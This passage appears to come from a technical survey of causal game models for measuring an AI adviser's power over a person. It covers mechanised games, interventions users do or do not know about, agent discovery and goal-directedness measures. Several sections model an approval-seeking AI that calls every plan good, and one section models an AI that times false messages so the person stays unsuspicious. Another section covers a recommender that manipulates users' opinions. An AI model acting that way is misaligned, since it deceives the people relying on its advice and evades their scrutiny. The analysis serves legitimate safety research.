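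This approach is useful for finding out what agents can do. In the plan-approval example, it would show that the person can always avoid a loss by rejecting the plan, but not whether they will, because the model doesn't include what they want. Kerkhove and colleagues note that a modeller could add payoffs, but they do not add any themselves.

### The costs of a decision node

A modeller who gives the person a decision node needs to know their payoffs, and Vonk and colleagues warn that obtaining these is demanding. Mistakes in the payoffs can change the conclusion entirely. Suppose the person's payoff from accepting a bad plan is −0.25 instead of −1. Accepting a plan without an adviser is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.125, so they accept every plan. An AI that says "good" no longer changes what they do, and the only power it could have over them is to get them to reject a plan.

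Equilibria can also be hard to compute. In the plan-approval example, each agent has only four rules that don't involve randomising. With ten kinds of plan and ten messages, the person would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rules and the AI would have 10¹⁰, or ten billion. Solving a game in parts can greatly reduce the work. Koller and Milch tested their method on a game in which landowners along a new road decide what to build, and each owner's payoff depends partly on what their neighbours build. With 34 owners, the game tree would have 3⁶⁸ endings, or about 3 × 10³². Their program solved the game in about an hour and 21 minutes because it could deal with the owners in pairs. The plan-approval example can't be split up this way, because the person's decision and the AI's rely on each other.

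Hammond and colleagues show that a game can lack an equilibrium of the kind these models use when agents forget what they previously did or knew and must randomise separately at each decision. This cannot happen in the plan-approval example, where each agent decides only once.

The standard form of these models also assumes that every agent knows the probabilities and payoffs in the game, which Hammond and colleagues describe as a common prior assumption. In the plan-approval example, the person has to know that 30% of plans are good and that the AI gets a payoff whenever the person accepts. But users often have little idea what an AI system's developers trained it to do. A modeller can represent this by adding a chance node for the type of AI that only the AI can see, though the standard form still requires the person and the AI to agree on how likely each type is.

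## Changes the person knows about and changes they do not

A developer who changes how an AI gives advice can announce the change or keep it secret. The effects may be very different, because people who know about a change can decide how to respond to it. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, gives a similar example of a supply chain, where the effect of a disruption at one company depends on how the other companies adapt and whether they know about it. To represent this, a causal game has to show how agents choose their decision rules as well as what happens once they have chosen.

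### Adding variables for the rules

Hammond and colleagues do this with a *mechanised game*. The modeller first gives every variable in the diagram an extra parent, called its mechanism variable, which describes how the variable is determined in general rather than its value on a single occasion. For a chance or utility variable, the mechanism variable represents its probabilities or payoffs given its other parents. For a decision, it represents the agent's decision rule. In the plan-approval example, the plan's mechanism variable has the value "good with probability 0.3", and the message's mechanism variable might have the value "call every plan good".

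The modeller then draws arrows into each decision rule from the mechanism variables that could affect the agent's choice of rule:

| Decision rule | Arrows come from |
|---|---|
| The person's rule for accepting plans | The plan's probabilities, the AI's rule, the person's payoffs |
| The AI's rule for choosing messages | The plan's probabilities, the person's rule, the AI's payoffs |

There is no arrow from the AI's payoffs to the person's rule because the AI's goals matter to the person only through their effect on the AI's rule. Someone who already knew that rule would gain nothing by learning the goals. The arrow from the plan's probabilities to the AI's rule is there because of an unusual case. The AI sees each plan before sending its message, so how common good plans are doesn't normally affect which rule is best for it. But if bad plans never occurred, it would make no difference how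 the AI's rule handled them, and more rules would count as best responses.

Hammond and colleagues find these arrows by extending Koller and Milch's test for strategic reliance to cover probabilities and payoffs as well. They prove that when agents choose best responses, the extended test finds exactly the arrows that could matter in some version of the game.

Finally, the modeller states a *rationality relation* for each decision, which specifies the rules the agent may choose, given the values of the mechanism variables that point to its rule. The relation can allow several rules, since an agent may be indifferent between them, but it must always allow at least one. Usually it allows all best responses. If each agent has only one decision, the policies that satisfy every relation are then the Nash equilibria. A modeller could instead let agents choose any rule close enough to the best,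 or have them choose at random.

### Why the mechanisms are not independent

Causal models normally assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. For example, a city can change the timing of its traffic lights without changing how car brakes work. This assumption lets a modeller represent an intervention by replacing one function and keeping the rest.

The assumption fails in a game, where changing one player's decision rule can change another's. If the AI starts calling every plan good and the person knows it, the person will stop accepting the plans it calls good, even though nobody changed the person's rule directly. Lucas made the same point about economic policy. Arrows between mechanism variables can show this effect, but a model that treats the person as a chance node leaves out the arrows into the person's rule.

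These arrows can form loops, unlike those between the original variables. In the plan-approval example, the AI's rule depends on the person's rule, which depends on the AI's. A loop can have several solutions, each of which is an equilibrium of the game. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to a causal question as a set of values, one for each equilibrium. A modeller can report the highest and lowest values, or check whether a statement is true in every equilibrium.

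### Pre-policy and post-policy interventions

A *pre-policy intervention* is a change that agents know about before they choose their decision rules. To calculate its effect, the modeller changes a mechanism variable and then finds the equilibria of the altered game. A *post-policy intervention* is a change that agents cannot adapt their rules to. The modeller finds the equilibria of the original game first, then makes the change while keeping everyone's rules the same. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on identifying the agents in a system, draws the same distinction.

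Hammond and colleagues stress that pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what agents know about them, although the names suggest a difference in timing. Suppose a developer alters an AI months before someone first uses it. If the user hasn't heard about the change and so trusts the AI as they would have trusted the old version, the intervention is post-policy. If a developer announces today that an AI will change next month, users can plan for it, so the intervention is pre-policy.

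### The university and hiring game

Hammond and colleagues illustrate these ideas with the job market example, in which the firm sees only a worker's education. As before, a job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university reduces a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. Half of workers are hard-working and half are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. If the firm knows nothing about a worker, it does better to hire them, since hiring is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average and rejecting is worth −0.5.

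The game has three kinds of equilibrium:

| Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree; it may treat graduates in any way | 5 |
| Half of the hard workers | Everyone with a degree and 80% of those without | 4 |
| Everybody | Everyone with a degree; it would hire at most 60% of those without | 7/2 |

When half the hard workers go, a hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 by going and 0.8 × 5 = 4 by staying away, so they are willing to do either. A lazy worker would get only 3 by going, so they stay away.

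Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm knowing, so the firm keeps its existing hiring rule. University lowers the worker's utility by 3/2 on average. In the equilibria where some or all workers normally go, the firm hires every graduate, so the worker gets 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. In the equilibrium where nobody goes, the worker gets 7/2 if the firm would hire a graduate and −3/2 if it would not. Hammond and colleagues list only these two values, but the firm could also hire graduates with any probability between 0 and 1, so every value from −3/2 to 7/2 is possible.

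Forcing a worker to attend also differs from seeing that they attended. In the equilibrium where half of the hard workers go, a degree shows that its holder is hard-working, so a worker who chose to go has an expected utility of 5 − 1 = 4. A worker forced to go may well be lazy, and has an expected utility of 7/2.

As an example of a pre-policy intervention, Hammond and colleagues imagine a lottery that sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament. The firm knows about the lottery, so a degree is no evidence of how hard someone works, and the firm hires everyone. The worker's expected utility is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 17/4. Workers do not choose at random like this in any equilibrium of the original game, so no amount of observing that game would show the lottery's effect.

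The lottery and forced attendance differ in more than what the firm knows. To isolate the effect of knowledge, one can calculate the worker's expected utility under each policy both ways:

| Policy | If the firm knows | If the firm does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody has to attend | 7/2 | −3/2 to 7/2 |
| A lottery sends half of workers | 17/4 | 7/4 to 17/4 |

In this game, the worker is never worse off when the firm knows about the change. A firm that doesn't know may reject people for having a degree, or for lacking one, when a degree no longer reveals anything about them. The low values all come from how the firm would treat workers it rarely or never meets in the original game, so we can't tell from its past hiring records how likely those values are.

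### What would have happened otherwise

The three steps for answering a counterfactual question are *abduction* (updating), *action* (intervening) and *prediction* (recomputing). In a game, the modeller also uses abduction to rule out equilibria that are inconsistent with what happened, and carries out all three steps for each equilibrium that remains.

Suppose a worker did not go to university, and we ask what their expected utility would have been if someone had forced them to go without the firm knowing. Their choice rules out the equilibrium in which everybody goes. If half of the hard workers go in equilibrium, a third of the workers who don't go are hard workers. University would reduce the utility of a worker who didn't go by 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 on average, and the firm would hire them, so their expected utility would be 5 − 5/3 = 10/3. If nobody goes in equilibrium, not going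 reveals nothing about the worker, and the answer is again anywhere from −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues give a single answer of 7/2, but this follows from their equilibria only if nobody goes to university and the firm would hire any graduate.

The answer can also depend on where the randomness in people's choices comes from. By default, Hammond and colleagues give each decision rule an agent could use its own independent random draw. Suppose a person accepts 80% of the plans an AI calls good, but would accept only 50% if they knew the AI was less reliable. The AI calls a plan good and they accept it. With separate draws, the two choices are independent, so the chance that they would have accepted the plan with this knowledge is 50%. But if both choices depend on how trusting the person feels at the time, then whenever they would accept with the knowledge, they would also accept without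 it, and the chance is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%.

Deciding which rules stay the same in the imagined situation is also difficult. If the agents don't know about the change, all the rules stay the same. For cases where they do know, Hammond and colleagues describe two possible principles. Under the *simplicity principle*, the modeller recomputes everyone's rules, ignoring the ones the agents actually used. Under the *closest possible world principle*, the modeller keeps as many of the actual rules as possible and recomputes only those that the change could affect.

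The two principles can give different answers. Suppose an AI gets the same payoff whatever happens, so every rule is a best response for it, and suppose it is in fact truthful. It calls a plan bad and the person rejects it. Would they have accepted if they had known that they would lose only 0.25 from a bad plan instead of 1? Under the closest possible world principle, the AI's rule stays the same, because the person's payoffs don't affect it. The person would still know that the plan was bad and would reject it. Under the simplicity principle, the AI might instead call every plan good. Its message would then carry no information, accepting would be worth 0.125 on average, and the person would accept.

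The closest possible world principle gives the more sensible answer here, since lowering the person's losses gives the AI no reason to stop telling the truth. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the simplicity principle can discard information, but they use it for most of their paper because it is easier to apply and closer to earlier work on causal models with loops.

### A false message and a known change of policy

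In the plan-approval example, suppose someone secretly tampers with a truthful AI so that it calls the next plan good regardless of the plan's quality. This is a post-policy intervention, so the person keeps following the AI's advice, and Dahl's measure for the two messages is still 1.

When an AI permanently switches from telling the truth to calling every plan good, acceptance rises by 70 percentage points if the person doesn't know about the switch and falls by 30 points if they do.

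Knowing about the tampering matters less when it is rare. Suppose the person knows that in one case in ten, chosen at random, someone replaces the AI's message with "good". When they hear "good", the probability that the plan is good is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 81%, so they should still accept. A false "good" therefore leads them to accept whether or not they know about the tampering.

The distinction also makes the "otherwise" in Dahl's definition more precise. Comparing the AI's message with a different message on the same occasion involves a post-policy intervention, because the person's rule stays the same. Comparing the AI with an openly different AI involves a pre-policy intervention, and so does comparing it with no adviser, since people will almost certainly notice that nobody is advising them. A modeller can therefore mix the two kinds of intervention in an estimate of the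 AI's power without noticing.

### Changes that only one side knows about

Hammond and colleagues work through cases where either every agent knows about a change or none does. In practice, an AI's developers know things about it that its users don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) lets the modeller specify which changes each agent knows about. For example, a worker might have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has new hiring quotas that it hasn't disclosed.

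They show that a modeller can build any intervention from four basic operations: fixing one of the original variables, fixing a mechanism variable, adding a variable, and removing one. They also prove that the modeller can always order the changes so that each agent chooses its policy when the game is exactly as that agent believes it to be. The modeller solves the game, fixes the policies of agents who know of no further changes, makes the next change, and solves the game again for the rest. If an agent believes in a change that isn't real, the modeller makes the change, lets the agent choose, and then undoes it.

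In the plan-approval example, suppose a shared-goal AI gives honest advice and the person follows it. The developer then changes the AI's payoffs so that it becomes approval-seeking. The result depends on who adapts:

| Who adapts to the new payoffs | What the AI does | Plans the person accepts | Person's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Tells the truth | 30% | 0.3 |
| The AI only | Calls every plan good | 100% | −0.4 |
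| The AI and the person | Sends messages the person ignores | 0% | 0 |

The first row could describe a system whose developer has changed its training goal but has not yet retrained it. The person does worst if the AI adapts and they don't. But they also lose out if they wrongly think a shared-goal AI has become approval-seeking, because they will reject every plan and give up the 0.3 they could have had from its advice.

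Mishra and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to show how much harm a false belief can do. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each decide whether to stay silent or testify against the other. They get one year each if both stay silent and two years each if both testify. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the other gets five years. The only equilibrium is for both to testify. Suppose someone falsely tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if they both stay silent. Alice now thinks that both staying silent is an equilibrium too. If she is equally likely to stay silent or testify, and Bob testifies as before, their expected total time in prison rises from 4 years to 4.5. Alice's share rises from 2 years to 3.5, while Bob's falls from 2 to 1.

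Silence makes sense to Alice only if she assumes that Bob has heard the same promise. This limits the approach when agents choose based on the game they can see and do not consider that others might see a different one. Many users of AI systems are aware that the developers know more than they do. Mishra and colleagues also note that their procedure is intractable in general, and they demonstrate it only on small teaching examples.

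Structural causal games are still in use. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) defines them alongside its own models.

### Finding out gradually

People often suspect a change before they know about it. A modeller can add a chance node for the type of AI and work out how quickly people learn about the change from the AI's messages.

Suppose the person starts out 95% confident that the AI is truthful and gives a 5% chance to its calling every plan good. In fact it does call every plan good. The person never finds out how accepted plans turn out, so they have only the messages to go on. A truthful AI would say "good" about 30% of plans, so each time the person hears "good", the odds that the AI calls everything good rise by a factor of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. They accept a plan if it is more likely than not to be good:

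| Plan | Chance that the AI calls everything good, before its message | Chance that the plan is good, after hearing "good" | Person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | Accept |
| 2 | 15% | 74% | Accept |
| 3 | 37% | 54% | Accept |
| 4 | 66% | 39% | Reject |

The person accepts the first three plans, as they would if they had no suspicions. They reject every plan from the fourth on, as they would if they had known about the AI's rule from the start. Their confidence in the AI's word falls steadily, but their choices change only at the fourth plan.

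Greater initial trust delays this surprisingly little. A person who starts out 99.9% confident that the AI is truthful accepts six plans instead of three. But someone who is completely certain never learns, because they give zero probability to the AI being untruthful, and no number of messages can raise a probability of zero.

Subtler dishonesty takes longer to detect. An AI that says "good" about every good plan and one in ten bad ones says it about 37% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from an honest AI's 30% without a long record. The person loses less on each plan, averaging 0.23 instead of 0.3, but the loss could continue for much longer.

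This calculation assumes that the AI follows the same rule throughout. An AI that accounted for the person's learning could call some plans bad to keep the person's suspicion low, and save its false messages for the plans whose acceptance benefited it most. To represent this, the modeller would need a game with many rounds, in which the AI's rule for each message depends on what the person has already heard.

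## Testing whether something is a decision-maker

A modeller who gives the person a decision node assumes that the person would change their decision rule if they knew the AI had changed its own. This is true of only some people. *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, offers a way to check. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

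For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would pick a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Someone who looked only at how well the rock blocks the pipe could wrongly conclude that its size was chosen for that purpose.

### The mouse on the ice

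The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets 1 for finding the cheese and 0 for missing it.

If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. The best choice changes with the ice and with the cheese:

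| Chance of ending up where it meant to go | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that learns about changes to the ice or the cheese from repeated trials and switches sides accordingly is an agent. A mouse that always goes right does equally well under the original conditions, so a tester has to make such a change to tell the two mice apart.

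### From experiments to a diagram

To build a diagram from such experiments, the tester starts with a list of variables and their mechanism variables, which stand for how each one is determined. The tester then uses a *leave-one-out* procedure to find out whether an arrow runs from W to V. They fix every variable except V, then change only W and check whether the probabilities of V change. If they change for at least one setting of the other variables, there is an arrow. The mouse example has three variables and three mechanism variables, so there are 30 possible arrows. The plan-approval example has ten variables in total, so there are 90.

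These tests show that both the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese affect the mouse's decision rule. But the mouse cares about the ice only because it wants the cheese. To capture this difference, *Discovering Agents* defines a *terminal* arrow between two mechanism variables. An arrow from W's mechanism to V's is terminal if V's mechanism still responds to W's when W no longer affects anything else, but stops responding when V no longer affects anything else.

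If the mouse learned that its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would have no reason to care how slippery the ice is, so the arrow from the ice is not terminal. The arrow from the cheese is terminal because getting the cheese is not a means to anything else in the model, and because the mouse would ignore the cheese's location if its choice had no effect.

The tester can now label a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism variable, and as a utility if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism variable. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

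In the plan-approval example, suppose the AI is truthful and the tester tells the person that they will now gain 1 from accepting a bad plan and lose 1 from accepting a good one. A person who wants the higher payoff will start accepting the plans the AI calls bad. If the tester instead says that the person's choice no longer affects any payoff, the person has no reason to respond to changes in the payoffs. The arrow from their payoff to their rule is therefore terminal, and their choice is a decision. The arrow from the AI's rule to the person's rule is not terminal, because the AI's honesty would not matter to someone whose choice could not depend on its message.

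### Whether people satisfy the assumptions

*Discovering Agents* proves that this method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires in the plan-approval example |
|---|---|
| Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of other agents | The person's choice affects their own payoff, and they do not share a payoff variable with the AI |
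| Agents choose best responses in every situation | The person knows about each change and works out what to do |
| Agents have a fixed order of preference among equally good rules | The person never switches between equally good rules for no reason |
| Only decisions have terminal arrows running into their mechanisms | Nothing that the modeller treats as chance adapts for the sake of its effects |
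| Testers can make each variable depend on its parents in any way | Testers can impose any payoffs and any decision rules |

People often fail to choose best responses, but a tester may still be able to recognise them as decision-makers. Suppose someone cuts their acceptance rate from 100% to 40% after learning that the AI now calls every plan good. They should have cut it to zero, but their rule has clearly changed. *Discovering Agents* notes that the method can detect a decision under weaker conditions than the theorem requires, though it may then also mislabel some non-decisions as decisions.

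People must believe what they are told about a change, and the change must be large enough to affect their best choice. If the AI starts calling one in seven bad plans good, a perfectly rational person will still accept the plans it calls good. A tester who tried only this change would wrongly conclude that the person does not adapt.

A fixed order among equally good rules matters most when the tester removes all the effects of a choice, because every rule is then equally good. People may still have reasons to prefer one. Many voters know their vote will not decide an election, but would vote differently if the parties swapped policies. The method would not label their vote a decision unless the modeller added another payoff, such as the satisfaction of supporting a party they agree with.

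The modeller must also avoid treating something the person controls as chance. For example, people may read an AI's messages more carefully when a mistake would harm them more. If the modeller has represented their attention as a chance variable, the tests will label it as a decision, and the modeller should redraw the diagram.

Testers can change an AI's rule fairly easily, but they have less control over people. They can pay someone to accept bad plans, but the payment only adds to the person's existing motives. To test how the AI responds, they must also hold the person's rule fixed, perhaps by hiring an actor to follow a script.

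The method requires agents to form separate groups, which rules out some important cases. If the modeller draws a single payoff for the person and the shared-goal AI, the method merges them into one agent, and the diagram can no longer show whether the AI has power over the person. *Discovering Agents* reports the same error in a model of a robot that helps a human whose preferences it does not know.

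The method also misses agents whose decisions affect their payoff only by changing what others expect of them, such as the AI that works carefully so that people will give it tasks. Careful work doesn't increase the AI's payoff when those people's rules are held fixed, so the tests label its decision as chance.

### Two misleading diagrams

Even experts can draw the wrong diagram. To stop a content-recommendation algorithm from manipulating users, Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original opinions. *Discovering Agents* shows that the diagram of this proposal fits two quite different systems.

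In the earlier example, political posts get 6 clicks from users they have stirred up and 4 from calm users, while apolitical posts get 5. If the designers train the predictor on records of users who became stirred up after seeing many political posts, it will predict 6 clicks for political posts, so the algorithm will show them. If political posts stopped stirring people up, new records would show 4 clicks, and an algorithm trained with the updated predictor would switch to apolitical posts. The algorithm's policy therefore adapts to how posts change users' opinions, which is what the designers wanted to prevent.

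If the designers instead train the predictor on posts that users see individually, it will predict 4 clicks for political posts whether or not a long series of them would stir people up, so the algorithm will show apolitical posts either way. *Discovering Agents* accepts that Everitt, Carey and colleagues probably had this kind of training in mind, but their diagram does not show how the designers trained the predictor. Mechanism variables show the difference, because only the manipulative system has an arrow from the way users' opinions change to the way the predictor works.

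*Discovering Agents* concludes that modellers can trust the path criterion for incentives only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of chance or utility variables. This condition is hard to meet for systems that learn from human behaviour, because a change in people's behaviour usually changes what the system learns.

The other error concerns *actor-critic* systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems using rewards. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. The critic is scored only on how accurate its estimates are, and the actor is scored only on the critic's estimate for the action it chooses.

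Suppose one action brings a reward of 10 and another a reward of 2. Once the critic has learned this, the actor chooses the first. If the rewards were swapped, the critic would revise its estimates and the actor would switch. The system therefore pursues reward, although neither part does so alone.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether influence diagrams were reliable, because a modeller might reasonably draw the actor as a chance node and the critic as the only agent. In that diagram, no path runs from the critic's estimates through the state of the world to the critic's payoff. The path criterion therefore wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world.

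The tests in *Discovering Agents* avoid this error. The actor's choice counts as a decision under these tests because the actor's decision rule changes when the critic's payoff-relevant estimates change. The correct diagram has two agents, so the single-agent criterion does not apply to it. A simpler diagram that treats the whole system as one agent choosing an action also gives the right answer. A manager who acts on an AI's forecasts is in the same position as the actor. Even if the AI aims only at accuracy, it and the manager together influence what happens.

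### Thermostats and frozen AI systems

A thermostat turns on the heater when a room gets cold. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on in a cold room, so by this criterion it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so *Discovering Agents* counts the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. The paper also counts the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The resulting policy is generally not an agent, because it stays the same once training ends.

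Language models are harder to classify because they can respond to a description of a change even when their weights are frozen. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model on navigating a grid to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. This resembles the test for terminal arrows because it checks whether the model still pursues the key when the key no longer serves a purpose, and in most runs the model did not.

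It is less clear that the model changed its decision rule. It could see the whole grid, so it may have followed a single rule throughout, such as "get the key if there is a door". The missing door would then be an observation, like the AI's message in the plan-approval example, rather than a change to a mechanism. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) criticises the earlier method for not defining what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only if they are included.

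The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. With all three included, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if they leave out correctness instead. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference.

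### People who stop adapting

Habits raise the same problem in people. Psychologists distinguish habitual behaviour, which depends relatively little on the value of its results, from goal-directed behaviour, which people choose because of its results. One way to tell them apart is to make the result less valuable. For example, after a rat has learned to press a lever for food, researchers can let it eat its fill, then see whether it still presses the lever.

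Anna and Ben have identical records of following a truthful AI, but a test of this kind would distinguish them because only Anna responds to the news that the AI now calls every plan good. If no other change affects Ben's rule either, his choice counts as a chance variable under these tests.

This label may be temporary. Ben might change his habit after a month of bad plans, so the result depends on how long the tester waits. He may also have formed the habit because the AI's advice was good, and might have formed a different one if it had been bad. In that case, Ben together with his past learning is an agent, just as the thermostat is an agent together with its designers. The label also applies only to this choice. *Discovering Agents* observes that people can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others".

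A person who does not adapt is not necessarily under the AI's power. Suppose Carla rejects every plan, whatever anyone tells her about the AI, the plans or the payoffs. The tests would label her choice as chance too, but the AI has no influence over it. The table gives the AI's power over each person when it says "good", compared with having no adviser:

| Person | Label for their choice | Power if the AI is truthful | Power if they know it calls every plan good |
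|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Decision | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | Chance | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | Chance | 0 | 0 |

The AI can have as much power over Anna as over Ben, but it keeps its power over Anna only while its advice is useful to her, whereas it can act against Ben's interests and still keep its power over him. Because Ben acts out of habit, a modeller who treats him as a chance node will measure the AI's power over him correctly, at least until his habit changes. If an AI caused people to stop adapting, perhaps because they increasingly relied on it, a chance-node model would become more accurate, but those people would be less protected.

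### Measuring goal-directedness by degree

Most people fall somewhere between Anna and Ben. MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that allows for degrees. They treat a system as goal-directed towards a payoff to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is trying to maximise that payoff.

For a single decision, they consider a family of models in which the probability of choosing action a is proportional to

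exp(β × expected payoff from a).

If β is zero, the model chooses at random. As β increases, it chooses the best action more reliably. If β is negative, it favours the worst one. The test uses the β that best predicts the actual behaviour. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model with this β gives to the actions chosen, minus the same average for random guessing.

For example, a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model predicts this with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The score is zero if the system cannot affect the payoff.

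This measure does not need mechanism variables, and researchers can use it when they don't know exactly what a system is trying to achieve. For instance, if they suspect that a recommendation algorithm is trying to change users' preferences but don't know in which direction, they can look for the payoff function over those preferences that best predicts what the algorithm does. They have to choose the right variables, though, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets an uninformative maximum score for pursuing its own actions.

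A good prediction can also come from a lack of ability. Someone who makes poor choices may not care about the goal, or may be doing their best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its abilities − random performance).

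In March and April 2025, researchers asked language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only imprecisely. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when its only task was to estimate a block's height. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, and encouraging them to try harder helped only somewhat.

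Both measures can be applied to the person in the plan-approval example, if we hold the AI's rule fixed and assume that the person is able to choose the best response:

| Person's behaviour | Score based on prediction | Score based on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows a truthful AI (Anna and Ben) | 0.69 | 1 |
| Follows a truthful AI's advice 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Rejects every plan when the AI calls them all good (Anna) | 0.69 | 1 |
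| Accepts every plan when the AI calls them all good (Ben) | −0.69 | −1 |

Ben's negative score for prediction comes from a variant that MacDermott and colleagues suggest for agents that do worse than chance. Their standard version would give him 0.69, because someone who reliably makes the worst choice is as predictable as someone who reliably makes the best one.

While the AI is truthful, Anna and Ben behave identically, so neither measure can distinguish them. To tell them apart, researchers still have to change the AI's rule and make sure both people know it has changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not generalise to new conditions, and suggest that applying it after interventions could help.

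Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective, partly because we can describe a goal in more or less detail. Ben scores badly if we describe his goal as accepting only good plans, but he might score well if we describe it as getting through his work without thinking about it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. This is less of a problem for a modeller choosing between a chance node and a decision node, who wants a model that fits.

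Rajcic and Søgaard's objection to treating other agents as a fixed part of the environment is more serious here. They imagine two mice competing for cheese. If one sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Likewise, scores calculated with the AI's rule held fixed leave out how the AI would respond to the person. Including that response requires a model of the whole game, and they warn that such models quickly become too complex to solve.

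## Formulas for an AI's effect on a person's choice

A modeller can apply Dahl's formula to a single message or to the AI's whole rule for choosing messages. A structural causal game can represent both, and the two results differ greatly even when a truthful AI advises a sensible person.

### Four versions of Dahl's measure

The *message effect* is the difference that one message makes when everyone's policies stay the same:

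P(accept | do("good"), π) − P(accept | do("bad"), π),

where π stands for the policies of the AI and the person. If the AI is truthful, the person's best response is to accept the plans it calls good and reject the others, so the message effect is 1 − 0 = 1. This is the closest of the four to Dahl's own examples, such as his threat to fail Jones. But it takes the person's trust for granted, and stays at 1 if a dishonest AI secretly takes over.

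The *policy effect* compares the AI's rule with having no adviser, and lets the person adapt:

P(accept | do(AI's rule = truthful)) − P(accept | no adviser).

A person who knows that the AI is truthful accepts the 30% of plans that are good. Without an adviser they accept none, so the policy effect is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. This calculation treats Dahl's "otherwise" as a situation that the person knows they are in. The baseline could also be another AI, such as one that openly calls all the good plans and one in seven bad plans good. Relative to that baseline, the truthful AI has a policy effect of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

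Because the policy effect is an average, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose half of all plans are good. A person without an adviser is then indifferent between accepting and rejecting, and might toss a coin. With a truthful adviser, they accept exactly the good plans. They accept half of all plans either way, so the policy effect is 0, although the advice has changed half of their choices. Calculating the effect separately for each kind of plan avoids this problem, giving +0.5 for good plans and −0.5 for bad ones.

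The *maximum policy effect* is the largest policy effect that any rule open to the AI could produce:

max over rules r of P(accept | do(AI's rule = r)) − P(accept | no adviser).

This version comes closest to the part of Dahl's definition of power that concerns what A *can* get B to do. It depends on what the AI knows and how the person responds, not on how the AI actually behaves. In the plan-approval example, it is 0.6, twice the effect of telling the truth, if the AI can commit to its rule in advance.

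Finally, there is the chance that someone who accepted a plan would have rejected it without the adviser:

P(would have rejected with no adviser | accepted).

Pearl calls this kind of quantity the *probability of necessity*. It applies "would not otherwise do" to the particular occasions on which the person did what the AI recommended. For the truthful AI it is 1, because the person would have rejected every plan without advice. The policy effect is lower only because the person did what the AI recommended on 30% of all occasions.

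| Quantity | What the modeller changes | Value for a truthful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Message effect | One message, without the person knowing | 1 |
| Policy effect | The AI's rule, with the person knowing | 0.3 |
| Maximum policy effect | The AI's rule, chosen to raise acceptance as much as possible | 0.6 |
| Probability of necessity | The presence of the adviser, in cases where the person accepted | 1 |

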